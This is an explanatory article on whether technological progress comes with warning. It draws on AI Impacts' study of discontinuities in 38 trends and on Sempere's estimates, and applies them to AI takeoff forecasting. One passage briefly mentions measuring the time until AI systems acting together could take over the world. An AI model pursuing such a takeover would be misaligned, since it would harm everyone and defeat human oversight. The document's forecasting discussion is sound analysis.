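# Does technological progress arrive with warning? Steady trends, rare large jumps and the case of AI

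## What does it mean for progress to arrive with warning?

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and methods will be able to do, and when. Forecasters most often take a record of past performance, such as the speed of the fastest aircraft in each year, and extend the trend. The next record often lands near the trend line, so anyone who drew the line had warning of it. Occasionally, a single invention reaches a level of performance that the trend would have reached only decades or even centuries later. The difference has become a practical concern with artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers disagree about whether the most consequential advances will continue the progress already visible or depart from it.

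Much of the historical evidence comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which AI Impacts, a small research group, gathered data on 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to the power of explosives, and looked for abrupt jumps. The group measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

### Metrics and trends

A metric is a quantity used to track progress. "Progress in cotton ginning" (the removal of seeds from cotton fiber) is too vague to plot. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists some more specific metrics: the amount of cotton a machine can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the amount users clean in a day, the amount cleaned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton, and the number of injuries to workers. A single new machine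 could change these metrics by very different amounts.

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that it will keep its shape. A linear trend adds the same amount every year, while an exponential trend multiplies by the same factor. If two quantities start at 100 and one gains 10 units a year while the other gains 10%, they reach 200 and about 259 after ten years, and 400 and about 1,745 after thirty. Forecasters who agree on the past data can therefore make very different predictions, particularly when the record is so short that both shapes fit it. AI Impacts treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and leaned toward exponential in ambiguous cases.

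### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a single advance well above what extrapolation of the past trend predicted. AI Impacts measures it by asking how early the advance came. In the group's own example, progress has been running at 2 units a year and the last record was 600. Five years later someone sets a record of 800. The old trend pointed to 610. The actual gain of 200 units is what the old trend would have delivered in 100 years, and 5 years really did pass, so the result is a 95-year discontinuity. As a formula:

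discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ yearly gain − years elapsed

For an exponential trend the arithmetic runs on ratios instead of differences. If g is the yearly growth rate, then:

discontinuity = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ ln(1 + g) − years elapsed

Suppose a metric has grown by 10% a year and then quadruples within one year. At the earlier rate, quadrupling would have taken about 14.5 years (ln 4 / ln 1.1). Subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of about 13.5 years. If a forecaster had instead fitted a straight line to the same history, rising 10 units a year to a last record of 100, the jump to 400 would equal 30 years of progress, and the discontinuity would be 29 years.

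Real cases can be far more sensitive than that to the choice of trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But the warships' growth had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward infinity at a definite date. AI Impacts found the *Great Eastern* only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

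The measure subtracts the years that passed, so a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once scores zero. That is reasonable, since the long-run trend turned out to be right, but the jump would have astonished people who had lived through the flat century. A "year" here means a year of progress at the earlier pace. In 1803 a balloon raised the altitude record from 4,000 to 7,280 meters, which counts as 1,693 years of progress because the record had hardly moved for most of history. In 1957 pellets shot into space were 864,000 kilometers away after a day of travel, which counts as only 35 years because records were by then climbing very quickly.

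AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is worth at least 100 years of earlier progress and moderate if it is worth between 10 and 100, and it ignores anything smaller. It also calls a discontinuity robust if the past trend was clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it. Book production in medieval Europe shows why this second label is needed. The data are noisy and come in steps of fifty or a hundred years, so a value a century ahead of the best guess would not be surprising, even though it counts as large. A researcher judged which discontinuities were robust, and only ten events in the collection produced one that was both robust and large.

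### Why the answer depends on the metric

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a 2,085-year discontinuity in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. On another standard measure of telecommunications, the amount of information a link carries multiplied by the distance it covers, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015. Both results are correct, because the cable delivered short messages quickly but carried very little information per hour. A 98-word message took 16 hours, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

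More ordinary choices of category and metric also affect how far ahead of trend a technology appears. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai, finished in 2009, was about 90 years ahead of trend among buildings but about 30 years ahead among freestanding structures, which include towers. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead in energy released per unit of weight but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. A claim that a technology "jumped" is therefore incomplete unless it names the metric, and it also matters whether anybody cared about that metric. Builders of record towers want height, for example, but few people buy a ship for its weight.

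Warning is also difficult because forecasters have to choose the metric beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects abrupt change, raises this objection against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a more continuous path. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Yudkowsky's argument that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which quantity to graph, even if it did not look gradual at the time. Trends can still be useful, but a smooth curve drawn after the event is weak evidence that anyone could have used it beforehand.

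### Jumps, changes of rate and effects on society

A discontinuity is one of several things that people have in mind when they call progress sudden. Another is a change of rate, a lasting rise in the speed of progress. The two can occur together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, beat the airspeed trend by 19 years, and average growth in the record went from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. But a change of rate can also come without any notable jump. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164, and yet no single record stood more than ten years above a straight line through the whole history. (Splitting that history into several shorter lines does produce four moderate discontinuities, which is the problem of trend choice again.)

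A change of rate is often worse for a forecaster than a one-off jump. After a jump, one correction is enough because the old slope still holds, but after a change of rate the error grows every year. On the averages above, a forecaster who kept adding 16 miles per hour to the airspeed record each year would have been 565 miles per hour too low after five years. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts kept the old rate after a single surprising record and started a new trend after two in a row.

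A large technological advance does not always have a sudden effect on society. The *Great Eastern*, a huge ship, never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Penicillin is among the most celebrated medicines, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis, one of the diseases it treats. The delay between an ability and its use also varies a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research guided by more than 100 experts, notes that software developers were widely using AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical AI systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

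### Smooth or jumpy, foreseen or unforeseen

Smooth progress is sometimes foreseen and sometimes not, and the same is true of sudden jumps. The smoothness of a curve depends on the technology and the metric, while foresight depends on the people watching.

| | Foreseen | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | Computer chips: computing power doubled about every two years for five decades, on a pattern that Gordon Moore had described in the 1960s | Solar power: installations grew rapidly while official projections kept them flat |
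| **Jumpy** | The first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919: 351 years ahead of trend in crossing speed, with a prize waiting for whoever managed it | A new superconductor, 1987: 140 years ahead of trend in operating temperature, against what theory suggested |

Forecasters often cite chips, but chips are not the only technology whose progress is predictable. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) concluded from data on many technologies that progress can be forecast, with errors that grow for forecasts further ahead.

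Solar power shows that institutions don't always use a regular trend in their forecasts. A graph by Auke Hoekstra, discussed in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, compares projections from the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook with what happened. In one of its main scenarios, the agency repeatedly projected that yearly installations would stay about the same. When installations rose, it raised its starting point and drew another nearly flat line. pv magazine reported on a study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which found the same underestimate of solar growth but largely accurate projections of total energy demand. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) reports that most other models of the energy economy also underestimated the spread of renewables and overestimated their cost. The price of solar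 modules had visibly been falling by about 10% a year since 1980.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 is the reverse case. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered a large cash prize for a non-stop crossing, and several teams were preparing when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight in a converted bomber. Aircraft already flew several times faster than ocean liners, so anyone who thought one of the teams would succeed could tell that the record for the fastest crossing was about to jump.

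Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, improved with almost no such warning. Physicists had thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. When Paul Chu of the University of Houston put a newly discovered compound under pressure, he told Time, known theories gave no reason to expect its working temperature to rise quickly, "but it shot up like a rocket". His group and its collaborators followed that clue and reached the 1987 record, more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

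### Warning time and response time

Warning time is the time between credible evidence that an advance is coming and its arrival. Response time is the time that those affected need to prepare once they accept the evidence. To prepare in time, they need a warning long enough to cover both accepting the evidence and responding to it. Suppose good evidence appears four years ahead, governments take two years to accept it, and preparation takes three. The preparations finish a year late, even though the warning time was longer than the response time. Response times of this length are common. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a computer chip plant, which typically takes three to five years to build.

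Smooth progress can leave very little warning time. If people first notice a technology when it has reached an eighth of the level at which it matters to them, three doublings remain. With a steady doubling time of four years, they have twelve years of warning, but with a steady doubling time of four months, they have only one year.

Writers on AI have often confused these things. They use "takeoff" for the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and some came to use "slow takeoff" for a smooth one. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time, since AI would be helping to build better AI throughout. One commenter there separates smoothness from predictability and from duration. Another prefers to measure the time from when senior officials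 accept what is coming to when AI systems acting together could take over the world. That interval starts at acceptance, so it can be compared directly with response time.

### Transformative AI

Warning would matter most for transformative AI. Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), introduced the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to mean roughly AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because readers kept underestimating the scale of this change, Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than that of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution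 or the two world wars. The definition specifies the effects but not the kind of system that would cause them, so it is broader than terms such as "superintelligence". For the same reason, no test score marks the arrival of transformative AI, and any warning has to come from proxy metrics.

What people should do now depends a good deal on how much warning they expect. AI Impacts argues that if AI arrives through a large discontinuity, it is more likely to come sooner than predicted, to shift power abruptly and to be dangerous, and that research should then focus more on how to prepare or be warned than on when present trends will reach human level. According to Astral Codex Ten, more gradual change makes it less important to get every technical detail right beforehand and more important to be able to steer governments and companies as new technologies arrive. Policymakers face what Bengio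 and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The evidence is also hard to keep current. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains why updates to the safety report began to appear between annual editions, and remarks that abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become footnotes in product announcements.

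## How often have technologies made large jumps?

Of the 38 technological trends that AI Impacts examined, 12 (32%) contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers were looking for jumps when they picked the trends, so this figure is not a reliable guide to how often technologies in general make them. A second estimate, from a list whose compilers had no particular interest in jumps, is about 10% of technologies. In both sources, the estimated chance that a typical technology makes a large, robust jump in any given decade is around 1%.

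### Finding the cases

AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. Some came in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora, some from personal contacts, and some from people hoping to collect a bounty the group had advertised. The researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. At the end of 2019, about fifty suggestions were still unexamined or only partly examined.

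For each suggestion, they looked for data on nearby metrics. To check a claim that fishing hooks suddenly became much stronger in 1997, for example, they might look up hook strength over time, the yearly cost of hooks, and the number of fish one hook could catch. Their choice of metrics depended heavily on what data existed. They avoided metrics that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and metrics that were nearly the same as ones they already knew had jumped. This left 38 trends in 21 areas.

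The method can produce enormous numbers when past progress was slow or the record is patchy. Between 10,000 BC and 1884, the height of the tallest structure ever built rose from about 5 meters to 169, an average of 1.4 centimeters a year. The Eiffel Tower added 131 meters in 1889, putting it almost 10,000 years ahead of trend. Counting only freestanding structures still standing at each date gives a much steeper recent trend and puts the tower 54 years ahead. On this second measure, Rouen Cathedral took the lead in 1876 by about four meters, which put it more than 300 years ahead.

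The results therefore depend heavily on which jumps count as "robust". Grace, who reported the findings in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), made those judgments herself. She accepted a 54-year jump for the Eiffel Tower as robust but rejected a 10,000-year one. She also rejected Columbus's second voyage, nominally a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, because there were hardly any earlier crossings to form a trend.

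### What AI Impacts counted

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| All (at least 10 years) | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| Large (at least 100 years) | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| Robust | 20 | 16 (42%) |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 (32%) |

The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, since one invention can move several metrics at once. Ten events account for all 14 that were large and robust:

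| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of structures (three trends) | About 8,500 |
| 1858 | The *Great Eastern* | Ship size (two trends) | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
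| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic (two trends) | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | About 500 |
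| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest operating temperature | 140 |

The last column gives years of progress at the earlier pace, so it is a poor guide to how much better each new technology was. The Pyramid of Djoser has a higher figure than nuclear weapons. The pyramid was 62.5 meters tall, a little under five times the previous record, while nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosive.

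Another five events produced robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years: the warship HMS *Warrior* in 1860, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 jet, the pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. The remaining 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the trend was too unclear for that to be remarkable.

Grace expected further checking to correct many details. She would not have been surprised if the list of robust events changed by one or two, but she would have been surprised if it gained or lost more than three. Overlap between trends is a bigger problem. The three structure-height trends were identical in 2650 BC, so a single pyramid accounts for three of the 12 trends behind the 32%. Counting by area removes this repetition but gives a higher figure, with nine of the 21 areas (43%) having a large robust jump. Broad areas give a jump more places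 to occur, an issue that came up again in the debate over the second estimate.

### Why rare events supply so much of the progress

On average, each trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities per year, or one in a thousand years, yet these jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Such rare jumps can contribute this much because each one, by definition, equals at least a century of progress. For example, if a metric gains one unit a year and also jumps by 160 units once in a thousand years, the jump supplies 160 of the 1,160 units gained, or about 14%.

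Someone who wants to know whether a jump will happen next year should start from 0.1%. If the question is whether a technology will reach a particular level of performance gradually or jump past it, the starting point should be 14%, which Grace describes as the chance that a given level of progress arises in a large robust discontinuity. Fears about AI often concern a particular level, such as the ability to do most human work, so 14% is often the more relevant figure. Among trends that had at least one such discontinuity, 38% of progress occurred in them.

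In an average trend, 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities. This share is higher than the yearly rate because most years bring no new record.

The 0.1% also depends on the method of averaging. AI Impacts calculated a yearly rate for each trend and averaged the rates, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. If one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has one in 10,000, their rates are 1% and 0.01%, and the average is about 0.5%. Pooling all the years gives two jumps in 10,100 years, or 0.02%. When AI Impacts pooled its own data, the rate of discontinuities was also around 0.02% a year, but thousands of poorly recorded early years dominate that figure. Averaging by trend seems better for a modern technology, although it gives a lot of weight to a few short histories.

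### Why 32% is at best an upper bound

AI Impacts asked people to name abrupt technologies, so its finding that 32% of them really were abrupt is little guide to the technologies nobody named. It wanted to see how easily it could find large discontinuities and what surrounded them, and it acknowledged that its cases were probably "heavily skewed" toward jumps. Grace therefore treated the 32% as only a rough upper limit, since large robust jumps are probably rarer among trends picked at random.

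Other errors could have led the researchers to undercount jumps. They followed some trends for only a short period, so they may have missed jumps outside it. Where data were poor, they could not call a jump robust even if one had happened. The project also led Grace to think that discontinuities were more common than she had believed. Early on, many suggested cases turned out to be smooth, which she took as a sign that real discontinuities were rare. Later the group received better suggestions and also found jumps in places where it had not been looking for them.

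Even so, about two-thirds of these hand-picked trends had no large robust jump. Some of them involve very famous inventions, so a reputation for being transformative is weak evidence of a jump in performance. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is often said to have transformed the American cotton industry. AI Impacts put it 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in cotton cleaned per worker per day, but Grace did not count that as robust because the record was noisy and unreliable. American cotton production was already rising just as steeply before the gin appeared. Particle accelerators progressed smoothly on all three measures the group tried.

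### Which metrics jumped most

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they came to what people wanted. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is a desirable characteristic that falls well short of the activity's purpose. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, roughly captures the purpose itself. A value measure, such as the price of books, also accounts for costs. The group separately distinguished metrics about products from those about basic physics, whole industries or society.

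| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 33% |
| Other kinds | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |

Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. If this pattern holds generally, measures close to what users and buyers want should jump less often than striking statistics about size or height. The three value measures had no discontinuities, though Grace noted that they were particularly hard to measure, which makes jumps easy to miss.

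The averages make the contrast look more solid than it is. Ship size and structure height together account for 46 of the 88 discontinuities. Nineteen of those come from two measures of Royal Navy warships, and all nineteen disappear if one assumes that the ships' growth was hyperbolic. Selection could also be distorting the comparison, because jumps in building height may be easier for outsiders to spot and suggest than jumps in the quality of glass, for example.

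Four of the ten large robust events were jumps in speed across the Atlantic. Most discontinuities of all kinds came after 1800, which may partly reflect better records. They have not obviously become more frequent since then. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. Record light intensity, for example, had been growing by about half a percent a year. Around the time of the argon flash, a very bright explosive light source from 1943, growth rose to an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years. A forecaster who has just seen a jump should therefore give more weight to the possibility of fast progress afterward. Grace presented this as a quick observation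 that needed checking, and there are counterexamples. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but on many measures no one built a larger ship for forty years.

### Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which includes aviation, condoms and roller coasters. Wikipedia's editors may favor inventions that are famous or well documented in English, but they probably weren't choosing for abruptness. Sempere read briefly about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether it had ever made a jump. He could therefore include technologies for which nobody has a usable data series, but the results depended on his own impressions, and he suspected that a person interested in discontinuities would see too many of them.

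He concluded that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 as "big": aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminum, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA). By his count, then, 24% of the technologies had a big jump at some point in their history.

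To compare this with the AI Impacts figure, Sempere assumed that closer study would confirm about a third of the 12 as large and robust. That would leave four out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to roughly 10%. The assumption resembles the 32% that AI Impacts had found among its own candidates, so the second estimate is not fully independent of the first. Sempere thought the robustness test was too strict. For instance, it excluded the fall in European book prices after the printing press, which he considered a real jump with poor records.

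He then estimated how long such jumps take to arrive. The average wait from a technology's first mention was 1,055 years, which implies a yearly chance of about 0.1%, but that average includes thousands of years in which little happened. So he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's origin if that was later. The eleven remaining waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which implies a yearly chance of a little over 1%. A technology picked at random would then have about a 0.1% chance of jumping each year, given a 10% chance that it is the kind that jumps and a 1% yearly chance if it is.

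The evidence for the 1% is weak. All eleven waits come from technologies that did jump, and on Sempere's own assumption, most of those jumps would fail the test for being large and robust. A constant yearly chance is also a simplification. He pointed out that a technology might need some minimum time before it can jump, or that jumps might cluster in the first generation after an invention.

He guessed that AI had a higher chance, 30%, of a large robust discontinuity, at perhaps 2% a year if AI is that kind of technology. One reason was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity, though other readers disputed this. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way and that more thought could change it substantially. He also said the probabilities might apply only while humans do the research.

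### The argument over selection and broad categories

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two projects had measured different stages of a narrowing process. Of all technologies, some are suggested as abrupt, fewer still look promising after a little research, fewer have a measured discontinuity, and fewer again have a large and robust one. The 32% is the share of promising candidates that turn out to have a large and robust discontinuity. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that become promising candidates. It is therefore reasonable to multiply the two, as he had in effect done.

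The researcher then checked the multiplier of one third against the eight technologies that were in both Sempere's list of 50 and the AI Impacts collection. Sempere had called seven of them plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of those seven, all large and robust. That is about 43%, which would make one third slightly too low. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to tell. If the true rate were 32%, two confirmed jumps out of eight would be about as likely as three.

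The more serious difficulty was that some categories were much broader than others. Robotics contains many separate technologies, while condoms are a narrow category. Even if jumps are very rare in single technologies, a broad field is likely to contain one somewhere, so the rate for a single technology must be lower than the rate for fields. The researcher thought that AI might be better treated as a broad field, but was unsure whether that was right for safety, because a jump in diagnosing cancer, for example, would be less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

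Sempere later split his list into 21 broad and 29 narrower technologies. Big discontinuities occurred in 24% of each group, while medium ones occurred in 29% of the broad group and 10% of the narrower group. This fits the idea that breadth matters somewhat, but there were only five big discontinuities in the broad group and seven in the narrower one, so even a sizable difference in their frequency could easily go undetected.

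Other readers questioned the 12 big cases. One accepted 24% as reasonable for the whole history of a field but doubted several examples. Use of a better product surges whenever it replaces a worse one, so a surge in the use of petroleum need not mean a jump in people's ability to heat a home or travel. The type of transistor that Sempere had singled out was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and another reader cited data showing that progress in computing power per dollar hardly changed when it appeared. The first reader also stressed that a jump somewhere in the history of AI is much more likely than a jump at one particular moment, such as when AI first matches people in general ability. Someone could accept the 24% and still put the chance of a jump at that particular moment at 5%.

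A broader complaint, similar to Yudkowsky's objection about hindsight, was that the distinction between smooth and abrupt progress is almost useless. The critic thought it better to ask whether the effects were abrupt for the people who had to respond, such as the Aztecs when large ships arrived. Sempere replied that he had not treated fast progress as continuous just because it came in steps. Radar improved gradually through several wartime versions, but he still counted it as a discontinuity because the whole development was so fast. His answer defends his list, but the objection is still a good reason not to assume that shocks are rare because measured jumps are.

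### Smaller steps and long waits

Progress can be uneven even without a large jump. In a 2005 study of technologies in several markets, the marketing scholars Sood and Tellis found that improvement was sporadic, with long flat periods followed by spurts. In lighting, gas discharge lamps did not improve for many years and lost the lead to arc discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost two decades, a substantial improvement put gas discharge lamps ahead again.

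*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. It separately estimates the size of the next improvement and the time until it comes, using the technology's own history and the behavior of the other technologies in the sample. The researchers assembled 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. They held back the latest five years for each technology and predicted them from the earlier data. Their model did better than traditional smooth curves, including the exponential of Moore's law and several S-shaped curves.

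These steps are much smaller than the jumps in the AI Impacts tables. Sood and colleagues counted any improvement in the best product on sale, "however small", as a step. Products also improve only when a company releases a new one, so a year-by-year record of the best product will look like a staircase even when the underlying research advances steadily.

A step that only makes up for a long wait scores about zero on the AI Impacts measure, though it may still surprise buyers who had assumed the technology had stopped improving. Technologies with long average waits tended to keep improving in large steps. A few years without progress are therefore poor evidence that a technology has stopped improving, especially if it has improved in large steps before.

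### The chance of a jump within ten years

If a jump has the same probability p in every year, the chance of at least one within ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. When it is also uncertain whether a technology is of the kind that jumps at all, that result has to be multiplied by the probability that it is. The published estimates then give:

| Estimate | Inputs | Chance of a large robust jump within ten years |
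|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, average trend | 0.1% a year | 1.0% |
| AI Impacts, trends with at least one such jump | 0.2% a year | 2.0% |
| Sempere, any technology | 10% chance of being the jumping kind, then 1% a year | 1.0% |
| Sempere, AI | 30% chance of being the jumping kind, then 2% a year | 5.5% |

Over fifty years, the first estimate rises to about 5% and Sempere's guess for AI to about 19%. The borrowed assumption and the selection of cases make the match between the first and third rows weaker evidence than it appears. Even so, for a large robust jump to be more likely than not in any one decade, the yearly chance for an ordinary technology would have to be nearly 7%, almost seventy times the 0.1% in the table.

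The table describes one metric at a time, but people who worry about a technology usually watch many. If each metric had a 1% chance of a large robust jump within ten years, somebody following 100 unrelated metrics would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Real metrics are related, which lowers the figure, but a jump in at least one of them is still much more likely than a jump in a particular metric chosen beforehand.

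A reader of Grace's findings raised a further problem, which matters most for fast-moving fields. Jumps are measured in years of progress at the earlier pace, so a technology that is already improving quickly can hardly ever jump a hundred years ahead. If a metric doubles every year, a hundred-year jump means multiplying it by about 10³⁰, and even a ten-year jump requires roughly a thousandfold improvement beyond the trend. A sudden hundredfold gain would count as less than seven years, so AI Impacts would have left it out of its tables. The historical rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a fast-moving technology will make a jump that is small in trend years but large in its consequences.

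## What caused the large jumps?

The ten events behind the large, robust discontinuities had several causes, some of which were visible years ahead. Most of the events fit one of four mechanisms, though a few could fit two.

| Mechanism | How it produces a jump | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossing | A technology improves steadily but cannot compete until it reaches some minimum, and by then it is far ahead of the record | First non-stop transatlantic flight, first intercontinental ballistic missile |
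| New physical principle | Researchers find an effect or a class of material with much higher limits | The 1987 superconductor, nuclear weapons |
| Decision to spend or build | Somebody pays for a thing far larger than anyone else had thought worthwhile | Pyramid of Djoser, *Great Eastern*, Paris Gun |
| First connection | A link carries nothing until it is complete, then carries traffic at full speed | Transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 |

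The tenth event, the George Washington Bridge, is hard to classify, and Grace was not sure what made it so long. The bridge crosses a very busy stretch of water, which may have justified an unusual expense. Its designer also relied on a new, unconfirmed theory that long suspension decks needed less stiffening. The finished deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, compared with the usual ratio of 60.

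### Crossing a threshold

In a threshold crossing, steady improvement on one measure makes a technology usable for a new purpose, and the record on another measure leaps. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped this way when planes gained the range to make the trip. The Wright brothers' first powered airplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have flown the 1,600 or so miles of an ocean crossing, Grace calculates, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and by the time planes could cross the ocean, they had been getting faster for 16 years.

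AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the 1919 flight at 106 knots (nautical miles per hour), while the fastest liners reached about 26. The 351-year figure implies that liner speeds had been rising by only about 0.22 knots a year. At that pace, gaining another 80 knots would have taken about 360 years, and the flight came ten years after the last liner record.

An earlier crossing shows that range was the obstacle. A few weeks before the non-stop flight, another crew flew the Atlantic in several hops. Their longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey, including stops, took more than ten days, so a liner would have been faster.

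Anyone could have roughly predicted the date of the first Atlantic flight, and the size of the jump, from public records and simple arithmetic. Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in October 1905, Henry Farman flew 146 in 1909, and Karl Ingold flew 1,056 in February 1914. The distance record was doubling about every year and a half, which would have brought it to 1,600 miles around the beginning of 1915, but the war began and the *Daily Mail* suspended its prize. Ingold had averaged about 65 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of a liner, and an Atlantic crossing at that speed in 1915 would have been about 130 years ahead of the trend for ships. The delay gave aircraft four more years to improve, so the eventual jump was larger. These estimates are rough, because a pilot over land can wait for good weather and come down if the engine fails.

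With missiles, the laws of motion made a jump unavoidable once one could cross the ocean. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so like a thrown stone it can go far only if it starts fast. If air resistance and the curve of the Earth are ignored, a missile launched at the best angle for distance has this horizontal speed:

horizontal speed = √(g × range ÷ 2)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. For a range of 1,600 miles (about 2,575 kilometers), the formula gives about 3,550 meters per second, or 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft in the AI Impacts series of transatlantic weapon carriers, the Lockheed Constellation of 1945, flew at 288 knots.

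AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* also works backward from the definition of a large discontinuity. To stay less than 100 years ahead of trend, the first missile would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometers. The Soviet R-7, which first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, probably traveled at around 10,000 knots. AI Impacts is unsure of the exact speed, but the jump remains at any plausible speed.

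Shorter-range missiles had already reached most of the speed needed to cross the Atlantic. The Soviet R-5, in service from 1956, had a range of 1,200 kilometers, which by the same formula means a horizontal speed of about 4,700 knots. A forecaster who knew this and expected ranges to keep growing could have predicted that the first transatlantic missile would be many times faster than any aircraft. Grace makes the same point about rocket speeds in general, and adds that the jump depended on rockets improving faster than planes. If planes had reached missile speeds first, or rockets had taken much longer to gain range, the record would have risen smoothly.

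In both cases the useful trend belonged to a technology that was not yet competing. A century of liner records contained no information about aircraft. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* finds the same pattern in the time needed to travel around the world. Aircraft replaced ships and trains as the fastest way, and then in 1961 Yuri Gagarin went around in a spacecraft in 108 minutes. Sempere remarks that nobody could have predicted rockets by extrapolating the real gains that ships had made. So a forecaster has to list the technologies that might enter, work out what keeps each of them from competing, and track those obstacles instead of the existing technology's record.

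AI Impacts offers two other explanations for the 1919 jump. The first is that flying was a more fundamental change than any improvement to a ship. This is true, but it would not have helped anyone predict when the jump would come. The second is that jumps are more likely in metrics that receive little attention. Liner companies competed openly for the speed record and improved it in small steps, while later aircraft records came in larger jumps, with less apparent effort to set them. But the 1919 flight is a poor example of neglect, because several teams were racing for a newspaper's prize.

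### A new physical principle

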